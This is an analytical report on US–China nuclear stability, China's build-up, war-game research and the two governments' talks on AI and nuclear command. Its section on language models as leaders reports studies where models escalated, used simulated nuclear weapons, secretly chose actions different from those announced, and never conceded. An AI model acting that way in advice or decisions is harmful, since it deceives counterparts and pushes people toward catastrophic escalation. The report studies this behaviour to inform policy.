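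Mistrust of a rival can also bias an automated system. Schwartz and Horowitz cite VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it mostly information that supported their belief in American aggression, so its estimates were biased toward that belief. The biased estimates contributed to the scare of 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

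### War games with people

War games resemble real decisions more closely than surveys do because players have to act, argue with their colleagues and deal with the consequences during the game. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a series of games with 580 players, including military officers, government officials and academics, and reported the results in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Some teams learned that they could hack the enemy's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own system was vulnerable.

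Many teams that could hack the other side did so. Schwartz and Horowitz report that in one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the teams with this ability launched a nuclear attack. Fear of being hacked encouraged players to delegate launch authority or automate their response, but gave them no immediate reason to launch first.

These results cast doubt on part of the usual account of the security dilemma, in which a frightened government fires before it loses its weapons. If real leaders behaved like the players, the more immediate danger from an American system for tracking Chinese launchers would be an American president who trusted it too much. China would react earlier and less visibly, by widening launch authority or speeding up procedures. Horowitz and Johnson made a similar prediction from theory, arguing that states with less confidence in their ability to retaliate would be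 more likely to automate. However, a cyberattack on command systems differs from a search for missiles, and players know that the crisis isn't real.

The number of countries involved may matter too. In Quek's laboratory games with a nuclear option, summarised on HKU's *Faculty members* page, two players mostly stayed at peace, even though striking first gave a relative advantage. Groups of more than two used the nuclear option much more often. American planners preparing to deter both China and Russia also face more than one opponent, although the laboratory players had no submarines and no populations to protect.

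### Language models as leaders

Researchers can easily run a war game with language models hundreds of times. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models of the time play the leaders of invented countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, often through arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Another 2024 study, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that these models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Small changes in how the researchers described the scenario also greatly changed what the models did.

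Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, then built a longer and more demanding game. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them as descriptions without numbers. Occasionally the game replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action had changed knew that this was an accident.

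| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 12 of 14 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 9 of 14 | 2, both through accidents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 14 | 1, by choice |

The last two columns count a model's game against itself twice because it played both sides. Tactical nuclear weapons are smaller ones meant for battlefield use. In 95 per cent of the games, both sides at least made nuclear threats or raised their alert level.

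GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in all eight games with a deadline, but in only one of the six without. If deadlines made no difference and each game were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the scenarios themselves may explain part of the difference.

GPT-5.2 had looked harmless for most of these games, and its opponents' forecasts reflected that. In one game, Claude wrote that GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat was a sign that its resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat and won. GPT-5.2 also misread Claude, attributing its habit of going further than it had announced to poor self-control when Claude's reasoning showed that it was deliberate. Jervis described human leaders misreading one another in much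 the same ways, and the models learned from text that people wrote.

Both accidental wars began after GPT-5.2 had already chosen an extreme action, a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. The accident then escalated each to all-out war. An accident is much more dangerous when both sides are already close to all-out war.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. The mildest action they took, a return to the starting position, made up about 7 per cent of actions. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to concede, or that they reason as if any concession would ruin their reputation. The rules of the game may also have contributed, since every game ended with a winner and a simulated leader has no family who could be killed in a war. Kennedy and Khrushchev,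 by contrast, each made concessions to end the Cuban missile crisis.

The table records how three products behaved in early 2026. Developers have since released newer models, so it should not be read as a forecast of how those will behave. Some tendencies may persist, though. When Payne and a colleague ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments with the previous generation of models, Gemini was also ruthless and OpenAI's models also cooperated to the point of losing. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) extends this kind of testing to decisions about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

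The results matter more for advice than for presidential decisions, which neither government proposes to hand to a language model. A staff officer might use a model to list a rival's likely moves or rank the available responses. If the model's output never includes a concession, the president's briefing may not include one either, and automation bias would make the omission harder to notice.

### How far the results apply to leaders

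Most people in these studies have never made a decision about war, though this may matter less than it seems. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens. More than 98 per cent of the effects pointed the same way in both groups, and almost 90 per cent did not differ in size. But Schwartz and Horowitz cite other research that found larger gaps on nuclear questions, and the MPs in their own study were calmer than the public about Russia's threats.

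Advisers may not correct a leader's mistakes either. In three large experiments, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were just as prone as individuals to biases that favour conflict, whether or not the group had a leader. In another experiment, groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals and changed it less when they received new information. A Chinese leadership that had decided the United States meant to disarm it might therefore be slow to accept contrary evidence.

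Research on people and on models broadly agrees that time pressure encourages escalation. Kertzer and two colleagues found, partly through an experiment that hurried its participants, that people favour retaliation when they judge quickly and instinctively, and diplomacy when they think carefully. GPT-5.2 became far more violent as a deadline approached, but the cause was probably different, because a model does not feel hurried and the deadline was the end of a contest for territory. A leader with about three minutes to decide on a launch would have little time for careful thought.

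The studies disagree more about whether threats work. British MPs and members of the public became less willing to resist after a nuclear threat, whereas in Payne's games threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. A 2015 survey experiment that Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston ran in China produced results closer to those of the games. According to HKU, respondents approved more of a leader who made concessions if the leader cited the cost to China's development or accepted United Nations mediation. They approved less if the leader backed down under American military threats.

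The British respondents were deciding whether to help an ally, while the Chinese respondents were judging a dispute over territory China claims. In a crisis over Taiwan, Americans would be in roughly the first position and the Chinese in the second, so the same kind of threat could make Washington hesitate and make it harder for Beijing to back down.

A test closer to the missile-warning problem would put trained officers in front of simulated satellite and radar screens and give them a few minutes to advise a leader. Half the officers would see each sensor's readings, and the rest would see only a single combined assessment. Some of the alarms would be false, and in some of those the satellite and radar readings would conflict, as in 1983. Researchers could compare how often each group recommended a launch, and repeat the exercise with officers from both countries to see whether the Chinese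 concern about missed attacks led to different advice.

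## How much of the build-up is reaction

Researchers running an experiment choose what to tell participants about a rival and can see how they respond, but China's leaders decided in private to expand their arsenal. Outsiders have to infer the reasons from dates, hardware and a few published speeches.

If China is mainly reacting to American weapons, its build-up should follow American additions, allowing for the years it takes to design and build missiles. It should also match the threat, with decoys and manoeuvring warheads to counter missile defence, and hiding places, spare launchers and early warning to guard against a disarming strike. It should slow when the threat eases.

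Many Chinese authors accept this logic themselves, according to CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), a survey by an American research organisation.

Other explanations for the build-up predict different patterns. If China's leaders want great-power status, they should copy the American and Russian forces, including parts with little military use. If they want political leverage, they should build fastest when relations are worst, whatever weapons the United States is buying. If they want nuclear cover for a war over Taiwan, they should seek more than a bare ability to retaliate. If the armed services and weapons makers are pushing for more, each should get a share of the build-up. If lack of money held China back, the arsenal should grow with the budget.

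### Six models of China's motives

Logan and Saunders (2023), in *Discerning the Drivers of China's Nuclear Force Development*, made the most systematic attempt to choose between such explanations. They worked out what force China would build under each of six models, then compared these with its force at the time and the one they expected it to have in 2031. They also looked at other indicators, such as how China responds to US policy, what nuclear plants it builds and who makes the decisions.

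| Model | What China would be seeking | Support found |
|---|---|---|
| Secure second strike | The ability to retaliate, however much American forces improve | Strong |
| Nuclear shield | The same, plus freedom to fight a conventional war by deterring American intervention | Strong |
| Great-power status | A force more like the American and Russian ones, for prestige | Strong |
| Bureaucratic politics | No single goal, because the force results from bargaining among leaders, services and weapons makers | Weak |
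| Theatre deterrence | Nuclear weapons for battlefield use | Among the least |
| Nuclear superiority | More and better weapons than its rivals | Among the least |

Three models with strong support are hard to tell apart because they predict much of the same hardware. Suppose an analyst considers each equally likely to be the main motive, and thinks the probability that China would build silo fields is 80 per cent under the second-strike and shield models and 70 per cent under the status model. After the analyst sees the silos, the estimates shift only slightly, from a third each to about 35, 35 and 30 per cent.

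Weapons that would probably not survive an attack are better evidence of China's motives. In 2023 the Pentagon reported that China was still building Jin-class submarines, although they are noisy and some Chinese scholars wanted to use them only for training. If the analyst thinks China is 60 per cent likely to keep building them under the status model and 20 per cent likely under the others, the estimated probability of the status model rises to about 57 per cent. These numbers are invented, and China's leaders may have all three motives at once.

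In CACR's *David Logan on His Newest Publication on China's Nuclear Buildup* (2023), an interview with a research centre in Washington, Logan said that China's force at the time still looked largely designed for retaliation, but that the force projected for 2031 fitted several explanations. He thought it fair to call American policy "at least one key factor", a modest claim given that his study found strong evidence for the second-strike model.

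Newer evidence makes the superiority model a little harder to dismiss. A bid for superiority would require a much larger industry for making warheads and their materials. Digi24's *Problema celor trei corpuri*, a Romanian account of a November 2026 Wall Street Journal report, describes a uranium enrichment plant nearing completion in Sichuan. Some American researchers think it will probably make material for weapons, which would end a four-decade pause in such production. China probably has enough material for about 1,000 warheads already, so the plant would matter mostly for growth beyond that number. But a government that had not decided how many warheads it wanted might also build such a plant.

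### Why the expansion came so late

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002 and had a limited national missile defence by 2005, but China did not start building its desert silo fields until 2020. Matthew Kroenig, who advised the Pentagon on nuclear and missile-defence policy from 2017 to 2021, asks in the Atlantic Council's *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* (2022) why China would wait two decades to react. Zhao adds that China did not greatly expand its arsenal after President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a national missile shield, in 1983. Since then, American forces have mostly improved gradually and in public view, while China began building its three silo fields nearly simultaneously.

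The delay is more puzzling because, by Wu's calculations, China was already vulnerable in 2000 and its leaders accepted the risk. An explanation of the build-up also has to include why they now want to be more certain that they could retaliate.

Cost may help explain why China waited so long to build up its nuclear forces. Mark Cozad, an analyst quoted by The Cipher Brief, said that Beijing had long avoided a build-up because of what an arms race would cost a modernising economy, and may now think its conventional forces are strong enough to let it spend more on nuclear ones. If so, China could have reacted to the United States in stages, first by making its few missiles mobile and later by building many more. The build-up could then still be a reaction despite the long delay, but the American threat was not enough by itself to cause it.

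Another answer is that Chinese leaders react more to who their main adversary is than to what that adversary builds. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) argues from Chinese sources that judgements about the main adversary have determined the size and shape of China's force since the 1960s. In the 1980s, China's leaders considered the force they had built against the Soviet Union sufficient. Deng Xiaoping, then China's leader, put economic growth first, and China chose not to deploy the neutron bomb.

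This is the closest thing to a test of whether China slows its build-up when a threat eases. China did slow down, although Deng's economic priorities might have led to the same result. Political hostility had eased, but American missile technology was still advancing.

### What Xi decided, and when

Zhao thinks politics is the main driver of the current expansion, and the dates support this. Xi Jinping took power in 2012 and that December told the missile force to become "powerful", a word earlier leaders had rarely used for it. In 2015 he made it a full military service, the Rocket Force, and in 2016 he told it to speed up its development. In 2018 he said China's nuclear forces at sea needed to "massively develop". Construction began in 2013 on a plant where China is thought to make the plutonium cores of warheads, according to Adevărul's *China își extinde arsenalul nuclear în cel puțin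 șapte situri secrete*, a Romanian report on an investigation by The Telegraph.

These steps came before some of the American actions that analysts cite as causes. In 2019 the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which had banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It first tested a ship-launched interceptor against a target resembling an intercontinental missile in November 2020, eight months after work on the silos began.

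According to Zhao, Xi expected the United States to become more hostile as China caught up with it, and thought a visibly stronger arsenal would make Washington more cautious and respectful. Xi's domestic repression and assertive foreign policy then alarmed Western governments, and he took their criticism as proof of the hostility he expected. In 2020 the Ministry of State Security reportedly warned that anti-Chinese feeling abroad was at its worst since 1989. In March 2021 Xi ordered the military to "accelerate" its work on strategic deterrence, a word the five-year plan had not used.

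Zhao calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. It is close to a security dilemma, but the steps that frightened each side were mostly political. Zhao refuses to choose between fear and ambition because a leader who believes that only power keeps China safe will pursue greater power for defensive reasons.

Debate inside China has narrowed as well. Around 2016 some Chinese experts argued over whether to expand the arsenal, but Xi's interest in a stronger force made their argument irrelevant. Senior civilian experts who doubted the wisdom of large silo fields lost the argument to the military and fell silent. Zhao thinks officials with only general instructions from Xi will do more than they think he wants rather than risk doing less. Mao and Deng had restrained the services and the weapons industry, whereas Xi's priorities gave them an opportunity. On this account, bureaucratic interests played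 a larger role than Logan and Saunders found, though mainly in carrying out a decision Xi had already made.

Zhao offers two more pieces of evidence that are open to dispute. The build-up surprised many policy experts, and shortly before foreign analysts found the silos, senior Chinese experts were saying that the deterrent was largely credible and needed only modest improvements. However, researchers linked to the Rocket Force's engineering university had argued for part of the build-up in 2019, writing that China must step up work on silos to ensure effective deterrence.

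Zhao also points out that Beijing did not blame the United States when the silos came to light. Chinese state media called them windmills. Zhao reasons that a government with a good excuse would have used it. But China has long kept quiet about its weapons because secrecy helps a small force survive. Beijing has since come closer to blaming the United States. A white paper published in November 2025 still does not acknowledge a build-up, but according to the Arms Control Association, it accuses the United States of deliberately "blurring the line between missile defense and strategic offense" and lists better early warning, missile penetration and survivability among China's responses.

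### Whether the weapons suit the threat

Silos are a poor answer to missile defence, as Zhao notes, because China could evade interceptors more cheaply with manoeuvring missiles or better decoys. Russia also fears American defences and developed unusual delivery systems, although it already had a large arsenal and was bound by treaty limits. But China has worked on such systems too. In 2021 it tested a glide vehicle on a partly orbital path, which could let a warhead approach from a direction that American radars do not watch.

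Silos make more sense against a disarming strike, but it is less clear whether China needed 350 more. By the earlier calculation, its 124 mobile launchers could already deliver more than ten warheads unless the United States located about 95 per cent of them. A cautious planner might well build the silos to guard against that case. But if China's leaders only wanted a reasonable chance of retaliating, as they apparently did for decades, they built far more than they needed.

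Other purchases, such as the bombers and the new silos for the DF-5, which is probably easier to destroy than newer missiles, do less to help the arsenal survive an attack. A search for status, or a wish to satisfy each military service, explains these purchases better than fear does. But a country seeking superiority would not stop at 1,000 warheads when its rival had 3,700. Xi and senior generals have called for "asymmetric" ways of balancing a strong enemy, and Zhao reads this as a sign that they do not think China must match American numbers.

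*The Strategic Intent behind China's Nuclear Buildup* (Kakihara 2026) argues that the arsenal is becoming a shield for coercion in Asia. It would make American intervention over Taiwan too dangerous, so China could use its conventional forces more freely. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox: safety from nuclear war makes smaller wars more tempting. The build-up would have this effect whether or not China intended it, so the larger force is not evidence of the motive. Chinese military writers seldom discuss such a shield directly. Kakihara also predicts that China will seek superiority later if the balance of power allows. This is hard to test now because, under the same theory, China would show restraint while it is weak.

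### Moves on both sides

In the table, a "documented" link means that officials or military writers have publicly given the reason. Such statements can be excuses, but they are better evidence than the order of events alone.

| Earlier move | Later move | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| 2002: United States leaves the ABM Treaty | By 2015: China puts several warheads on some DF-5 missiles | Inferred by analysts |
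| 2011–12: United States shifts its military focus towards Asia | 2012–16: Xi orders a "powerful" missile force | Inferred from Xi's speeches |
| 2018: United States plans a low-yield submarine warhead, mainly to answer Russia | From late 2018: Chinese strategists worry about American nuclear use over Taiwan | Documented fear, but no confirmed Chinese weapon in reply |
| 2019: United States leaves the INF Treaty | March 2020: China starts its desert silo fields | Timing only |
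| 2021: Analysts find the silo fields | 2023–26: A US commission, then Congress, seek preparations for adding warheads to missiles | Documented, with Russia as a joint reason |
| Nuclear testing programmes abroad | October 2025: Trump orders American nuclear tests | Documented, citing "other countries" |
| January 2025: Trump orders Golden Dome | November 2025: China's white paper promises better missile penetration | Documented for missile defence in general |
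| January 2025: Trump orders Golden Dome | October 2026: Chinese satellite fires at a missile in flight | Timing only |

*The Security Paradox in China-U.S. Relations* (Burds, 2024) suggests that American missile defence may have prompted China's first use of multiple warheads, the link in the first row. The silo fields, the largest item in the table, have one of the weakest links to American actions. In October 2020 a senior Chinese diplomat described possible American missile deployments in Asia as a severe threat to the survival of China's nuclear forces, but crews had already been digging the silos for seven months.

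The strongest links between the two countries' weapons decisions date from after 2021. American officials cite China's silos when they ask for more warheads, and Beijing cites American missile defence. Fear of the other side's weapons may therefore explain each government's next steps better than it explains how the expansion began. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative told the Journal that the world seemed to be on the verge of an "action-reaction" arms race. China's foreign ministry responded to such claims by saying that China had no intention of racing anyone.

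Kroenig's doubts about an arms race also apply to the United States. He too attributes most American purchases to the need to replace ageing equipment, and the few exceptions to Russia. He quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, on Soviet spending: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

Kroenig mostly looks for states matching each other's nuclear weapons. A state that feels threatened may instead add warheads to get past interceptors or dig silos beyond the range of conventional missiles. Kroenig acknowledges that American missile defences seem to have motivated Russia's unusual weapons, which is a reaction of this kind. Northrop Grumman, which is building the Sentinel missile, helps fund the Atlantic Council's nuclear work, but this does not affect whether the argument about timing is sound.

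### What AI has added

AI explains very little of what China has built so far. Work on the silos began more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, and work on the warhead-core plant about seven years before that. Earlier kinds of AI were already a concern when China planned the silos. The Pentagon's Maven programme began in 2017, and Chen and Zhu wrote about AI and mobile missiles in 2018. But Xi had already told the Rocket Force to hurry in 2016, and Zhao says experts have little influence, so it is doubtful that an academic report changed the plan.

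A silo lasts for decades, so Chinese planners in 2019 had to guess how well the United States would be able to find mobile launchers in 2040. They may have expected better software and cheaper satellites, and built silos partly because they no longer trusted mobile launchers to stay hidden. No published Chinese document shows this, and even if one did, it would be hard to separate the influence of the software from that of the satellites.

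The recent slowdown is not evidence that AI is speeding up warhead production either. AI improved very quickly in 2025, when China added only about 20 warheads. Production follows decisions made years earlier, so the fears PLA researchers expressed in 2026 could not have affected it yet. If those fears reach Xi, the first signs should be measures that make China's missiles harder to find, such as decoys, more tunnels, and launchers that move more often. More warheads would be weaker evidence, since worry about missile defence or a desire for status would also explain them.

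### Why the motive matters

If China mainly fears a disarming strike, the United States could slow the build-up by limiting its missile defences or openly accepting mutual vulnerability. Logan and Saunders advise Washington to expect Chinese responses to new weapons and defences and to count those responses among the drawbacks. If China wants the build-up to deter US intervention in a war over Taiwan, the same concessions could make that war more likely, and the United States would need to pay more attention to conventional forces in the region.

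If China is building up for status, the policy response should be different again. Logan and Saunders expect American forces to set the standard for what a great nuclear power should have, so an American build-up could raise China's target even if Beijing felt no less safe. They suggest presenting arms control talks as recognition of China's standing, since Beijing will resist any agreement that fixes it in an inferior position.

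Kroenig thinks the United States should keep its present strategy and add a modest number of warheads. He thinks China might not respond, and that an arms race would be better than a failure of deterrence. If he is wrong about China's motives, the extra warheads would help cause the larger Chinese force they were meant to offset.

American reassurance might fail even if China is frightened. Zhao describes a belief among Chinese leaders that Washington behaves reasonably only under pressure. A leader who thinks this way could take an American concession as proof that the build-up was working and order more of it. The Chinese survey respondents who read a conciliatory American step as weakness reasoned similarly. *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao 2026) attributes the state of the nuclear relationship more to widening gaps in perception than to deliberate design.

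Zhao also thinks that Beijing has not fixed a final number and reviews its needs step by step. If so, an American concession would be risky but could help show why China is building. Suppose the United States capped its interceptors at a level that could stop a North Korean attack but not a Chinese one. If fear of missile defence was driving the build-up, China would then have less reason to add warheads. If it kept adding them at the same rate for several years after existing orders were filled, that fear would look like a much weaker explanation.

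## What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China have never tried a trade of that kind. No agreement between them limits nuclear weapons, interceptors or sensors, and most of what they have agreed is short statements and plans for more talks. The record is still useful because it shows what wording each government will and won't sign.

### From suspended talks to Shenzhen

In November 2023 officials from the two countries met for what China called "consultations" on arms control. The Americans asked for more openness about China's nuclear forces and for steps to reduce risk, but made little progress, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. China suspended the talks in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Those sales had gone on for decades and cannot have surprised Beijing. China probably valued the talks less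 than Washington did, so it could suspend them in protest without giving up much.

Four months later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This appears to be the only commitment on AI and nuclear weapons that the two governments have put in writing. Neither has published definitions or procedures to go with it.

In its arms-control white paper of November 2025, China acknowledged an interest in reducing nuclear risks. Its main proposal was that all five permanent members of the UN Security Council adopt its no-first-use policy, which critics call unenforceable. According to Xinhua's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent, predictable* (2026), a Chinese defence spokesperson was asked in June 2026 about reports of a growing arsenal and replied that China keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires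 and never joins arms races. China is badly placed to negotiate about a build-up it does not admit to.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing its main limits while negotiators worked on a replacement, but Donald Trump refused, according to Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, a Polish analysis. Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. The expiry matters to Beijing because the treaty also limited how many warheads the United States could deploy against China.

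The two governments made more practical commitments during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. They agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). China had proposed the memorandum. Progress on it was slow because the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about its scope, according to Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of reporting by Hong Kong's South China Morning Post. Existing military channels are designed for incidents such as collisions at sea, and experts consider them inadequate for a nuclear crisis. China seems more willing to discuss crisis management than how many missiles it has.

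On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, the first summit of its kind. In the fourth and last point of their declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives in full, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". They set no date for it and did not mention AI.

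Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed the sentence about nuclear war in 1985. The five permanent members of the Security Council repeated it in January 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine. Putin admitted after the summit that the declaration's goals were not ambitious and that nobody would have to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

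China has traditionally insisted that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will discuss arms control with them, and Xi's published remarks did not repeat the condition, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That omission may matter more than what he said. But Trump told Fox News that morning that when he asks China to stop building, China asks whether he will cut 2,000 weapons. If Trump described the exchange accurately, China still holds to its condition in private.

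### What human control leaves out

The summit also produced an unwritten understanding. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains this. China's state news agency published a more general remark, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

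Bessent's version covers more than the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear use, but it may require less. A person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, for instance by approving a recommendation they have no time to check. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

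These promises don't cover missile warning, the search for targets or advice to commanders, so both governments could keep them and still do much of what the other fears. For example, American software could find most of China's mobile launchers, a second program could rank the ways to strike them, and a president could pick the first option on the list. Or Chinese software could merge satellite and radar data into a single warning, and Xi could order a launch with two minutes left to decide. A human would make the decision in both cases, but software would supply the information and, in the first, the options.

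Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could fall into automation bias in wartime.

The 2024 promise to keep nuclear launch decisions under human control was easy to make because neither government wanted a computer to launch its missiles. By Glaser's reasoning, it is not evidence of either government's motives, since an aggressive state would make it as readily as a frightened one. But it does make an automatic retaliation system like the Soviet Perimetr harder to justify, and it would embarrass a leader who threatened to let a machine decide whether to launch.

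Bessent's version could constrain the United States if both sides took it seriously. If shooting down another country's rocket counts as a major military action, a person would have to approve each shot by Golden Dome's space-based interceptors, and the system might then be too slow to work. The Pentagon would probably say that interceptors are defensive and that the understanding does not apply to them.

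### Limits on numbers

China publicly argues against limits by pointing out that the American stockpile is about six times the size of its own. A freeze at present levels would make that gap permanent. Even if the United States cut the 2,000 warheads that Trump mentioned, it would have 1,700 left, almost three times China's total.

Portal Obronny gives more weight to secrecy. A treaty that inspectors can verify requires each side to reveal where its weapons are, and a country that depends on hiding them would be giving its enemy a list of targets. If this is China's main objection, a better offer on numbers won't overcome it. The objection is weaker for missiles in silos, because the United States already knows where the silos are. Inspectors could count the missiles there without exposing any mobile launchers. But the inspections would also reveal which silos are empty, and an attacker could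 then ignore those.

The European Council on Foreign Relations discusses a voluntary limit, based on New START, of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each country. It cites the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China would stay below that number even if it filled every launcher. The Pentagon's count supports this, with 550 launchers for intercontinental missiles, 72 submarine tubes and about 20 bombers, for a total of about 642. China could therefore accept the limit without giving up anything it has built, and would gain formal equality with the United States and Russia.

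The United States would gain some assurance that China's force would stop growing at about that size. But a limit on launchers does not limit the warheads on them, so the Air Force could still put three on each Minuteman and China could still put three in each silo. Satellites could count silos, submarines and bombers fairly well, but not mobile launchers. The council warns that the arrangement could become unstable without formal verification.

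### Accepting mutual vulnerability

A US statement accepting mutual vulnerability would most directly address China's fear of a disarming strike. According to Zhao, mainstream Chinese analysts judge how aggressive a state's nuclear strategy is by whether the state would use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it aims to win a nuclear war. They think US strategy is aggressive by both measures, partly because American scholars debate whether the United States could disarm its rivals and partly because officials endorse damage limitation. American officials see damage limitation as a sensible use of superior forces and deny that they seek to fight a nuclear war.

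The American objection concerns allies and Taiwan. The United States has promised to defend Japan, South Korea and Australia, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and keeping that promise would put American cities at risk. If Washington declared that it could never protect those cities from China, allied governments might doubt the promise and consider building their own nuclear weapons. Beijing might also decide that the United States would stay out of a war over Taiwan.

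These are serious concerns, but a declaration would not create the vulnerability. Allied governments can read the same estimates of China's forces as everyone else, and the United States defended West Germany for decades while Soviet missiles could destroy American cities.

Inspectors cannot verify what leaders think, and the next US president could withdraw the statement. China would have to look for evidence in US weapons decisions, such as buying fewer interceptors or not adding warheads to silo missiles.

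China's proposal for a shared no-first-use pledge has the same weakness, because neither government would fully believe the other's promise. American strategists expect Beijing to threaten nuclear escalation if it is losing a conventional war, whatever it has promised. American allies would also object to this pledge, because the US promise to defend them includes a possible nuclear response to an overwhelming conventional attack.

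### Notice of missile launches

Advance notice of test launches is the easiest of the proposals to agree on. Russia has such an agreement with both the United States and China, but the United States and China have none with each other. China voluntarily gave notice of its 2024 and 2026 tests in the Pacific while rejecting calls for a new agreement, so it seems to see some value in giving notice but to prefer choosing when to do so.

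Advance notice of a test would make warning crews less likely to mistake it for an attack, provided the notice reaches them. Norway told Russia in advance about its 1995 research rocket, but the message did not reach the radar operators. The United States and Russia run risk-reduction centres around the clock to pass on such messages, and Washington used its centre on 11 September 2001 to assure Moscow that its defensive alert was not aimed at Russia. China could set up a similar centre.

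Compliance would be easy to check because warning satellites detect long-range launches within minutes. The PLA might object to giving a rival time to position ships and aircraft to observe its tests, though American satellites already observe much of the testing. A notification agreement would not ease China's fear of a disarming strike, because no attacker would give notice. The day before the Shenzhen summit, NTI's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) proposed talks on launch notification, which the three leaders' promised dialogue could include.

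### Limits on interceptors and search software

China has asked the United States to give up missile defence, according to Portal Obronny. A cap on missile defence would help China more than almost anything else Washington could offer, because Chinese planners could stop preparing for defences that do not yet exist. The Trump administration would refuse a cap while Golden Dome remains one of its main military programmes, and many members of Congress want at least enough interceptors to stop a North Korean missile attack.

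A cap would also be harder to check than it once was. Satellites can count interceptor silos on the ground, but an interceptor in orbit can pass for an ordinary satellite, as China's Shiyan-33 did for seven months. The number of interceptors also doesn't show how well they work. If a treaty allowed 100, each with a 30 per cent chance of destroying a warhead, they would stop about 30 warheads in a large attack. If better software for recognising decoys doubled that chance, they would stop about 60, but China would still see 100 interceptors.

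A ban on using AI to track nuclear forces would address the fear that Chinese military researchers describe, but it is even less likely to be agreed. Both militaries want such tools for conventional war, and no inspection could show that a government had deleted a recognition model, since it could keep a copy on any computer.

The two governments could limit radar satellites, because others can count them and follow their orbits. But those satellites also track ships and storms, and private companies own a growing number of them. China can get much of the same protection without a treaty, and without having to trust anyone, by adding decoys and moving its launchers more often.

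### Separating nuclear from conventional command

A war over Taiwan would be less likely to escalate by accident if each country used separate satellites, transmitters and missile units for nuclear and conventional war. But separating them would be expensive for the United States, and China may think that mixing them discourages American attacks.

Separation would also make it easier for the United States to disarm China. Suppose 10 of 100 similar launchers carry nuclear warheads. If China moved those 10 into clearly marked units, American commanders could avoid them in a conventional war, but an American president trying to disarm China would have to find only 10 launchers instead of 100. China could accept that risk more easily for its communication links than for its missiles, and more easily still if its long-range force inland were safe.

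Verification would be weak because neither side could inspect the inside of the other's satellites. A government that declared a satellite purely nuclear would have a strong incentive to keep using it for conventional war, because the declaration might protect the satellite from attack. Each side could still separate some of its own nuclear systems from its conventional ones without an agreement, and would benefit because an enemy would have less reason to attack links used only for nuclear forces.

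### Sharing safeguards against false alarms

NTI also proposed that each country regularly conduct "fail-safe" reviews of its own nuclear weapons and command systems for dangers from AI. These reviews need no verification, because a country that finds a fault in its own warning system benefits from fixing it whether or not its rival does the same. The two sides could then share methods without sharing data, such as ways to test software that combines sensor readings or to show officers that two sensors disagree. These steps would not address the fear of a disarming strike, but they would make launch on warning less dangerous for both countries.

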